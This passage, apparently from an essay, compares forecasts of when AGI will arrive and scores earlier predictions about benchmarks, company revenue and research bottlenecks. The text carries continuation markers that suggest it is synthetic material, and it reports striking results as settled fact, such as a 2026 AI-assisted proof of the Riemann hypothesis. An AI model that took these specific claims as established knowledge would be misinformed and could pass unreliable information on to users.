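Several well-known forecasters expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. Legg's estimate comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Hassabis's from The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). Khoja and Hiscott made their forecast in October 2025. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in it, according to a note on their essay.

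| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people can do |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Within two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Adam Khoja, October 2025 | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | A public model that scores above 95 on the ten-ability scale |
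| Daniel Kokotajlo, late 2025 | About 2030 | Human-level AI; his group's model uses the best professionals as its standard |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | About 2033 | The site's own criteria, which are easier than many definitions |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Better than 90% of professionals at desk work, at a limited cost |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the view in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, and NVIDIA's Huang took a similar view that month. Marcus, by contrast, holds that AGI "is not imminent". That claim rules out 2027 but perhaps not 2032, so it will be hard to prove wrong. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues said that AGI needed new ideas.

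Differences in definition explain some of the spread. Legg and Hassabis, who work at the same company, do not contradict each other, because minimal AGI should come before a system with every human ability. But definitions cannot explain why Hassabis expects AGI about 20 years earlier than the panel, since his standard is at least as demanding. His access to unreleased models is a reason to take his forecast seriously, but he also runs a company that benefits from high expectations. The panel answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which might have changed its forecast.

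Forecasters have revised their AGI dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, had previously expected AGI in about 2027. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it was about a decade away. Over a longer period, though, predicted dates have become much earlier. In 2020, the Metaculus median was about 2070.

### How trend forecasts turned out

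Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, unless one agrees with Brockman. Past forecasts give little reason for trust. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from earlier failed predictions. But people have made many smaller predictions whose deadlines have passed.

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

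| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

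These are good forecasts for a year of very fast change, but the task was easier than it looks because some participants already knew about OpenAI's o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% soon after the survey opened. Even this optimistic group forecast far too little revenue, partly because the starting figure was already out of date.

Survey participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than those who expected them later, so the survey does not support treating accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence for AGI by 2030. Some people with long timelines accept that benchmark scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores measure progress towards AGI, and benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement.

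Predictions by the heads of AI companies are harder to score. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a 2023 interview in which Amodei said that in two or three years a model could seem like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. This looks right, since by 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for reading, writing and mathematics on the ten-ability scale, and its lack of long-term memory hardly matters in a conversation that short. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen, and he named no test for it.

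A bolder prediction, that AI will surpass Nobel laureates in many fields, is still unresolved. Khoja and Hiscott report that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2025 that this would happen by the end of 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 Amodei gave a similar forecast of one to two years. Models have reached that level in mathematics, but both forecasts cover many fields, and the best model still fails more than half of the projects on the freelance test.

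Models improved about as quickly as supporters of the strict scaling view hoped, but much of the improvement came from training them to reason, which that view leaves out.

### How cautious forecasts turned out

Expert panels have tended to predict progress later than it came. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain an error this large.

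In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. In 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. One event cannot show that the 30% forecast was wrong, but this one came 14 years before the deadline.

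The panel's forecasts also imply that trends will slow. In spring 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. Doubling every seven months would take it there by September 2027. Before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours the experts expected for the end of the year. This record is a reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but it does not show by how much, because a missing breakthrough could still delay AGI after AI systems pass every benchmark.

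### How predictions about bottlenecks turned out

Khoja and Hiscott predicted in October 2025 that ordinary research would close every gap except continual learning, which would need a breakthrough. A year later, the forecast is holding up fairly well, although there is no clear sign that the gap in physical intuition has closed.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues predicted that matching human efficiency on the ARC puzzles would take new science. That prediction has fared less well, because contest entries on limited hardware have since closed much of the efficiency gap, apparently through careful engineering. The group's broader claim that AGI needs new ideas is still untested.

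Villalobos and colleagues, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, estimated that models would use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They may be right, but a data shortage has not yet slowed pretraining at OpenAI, where the loss fell faster in 2026 than before.

### Wrong about the date, perhaps right about the method

Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong as a forecast of the next few years. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Some of that rise may reflect test questions that leaked into the training data, since GPT-4 could often guess answer options that researchers had hidden from it, but leaks cannot explain the proofs of 2026.

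The essay's title has held up better as a claim about method, given that OpenAI's pretraining loss did not improve for a long time after GPT-4. Some of the strongest systems of 2026 also rely on explicit programs, as Marcus wanted, though these are written by a language model rather than by a separate symbolic component.

Many researchers in the AAAI survey were partly right in the same way. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as people. According to Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, imagined a language model that proposes an answer and a symbolic component that checks it. Mathematicians now use this arrangement when they have a model write a proof and a conventional program verify it. But the checker is a small part of the system,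 and the network does most of the reasoning, so "at least half" looks too high.

AAAI's panel also wrote in March 2025 that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the problem of false statements soon. They have been right so far, although the rates of false statements have fallen sharply. The survey's main result cannot be judged until AGI exists. If AGI arrives in 2028 with the help of a new way to learn from experience, the 76% will have been right about scaling, even any who did not expect AGI until 2090.
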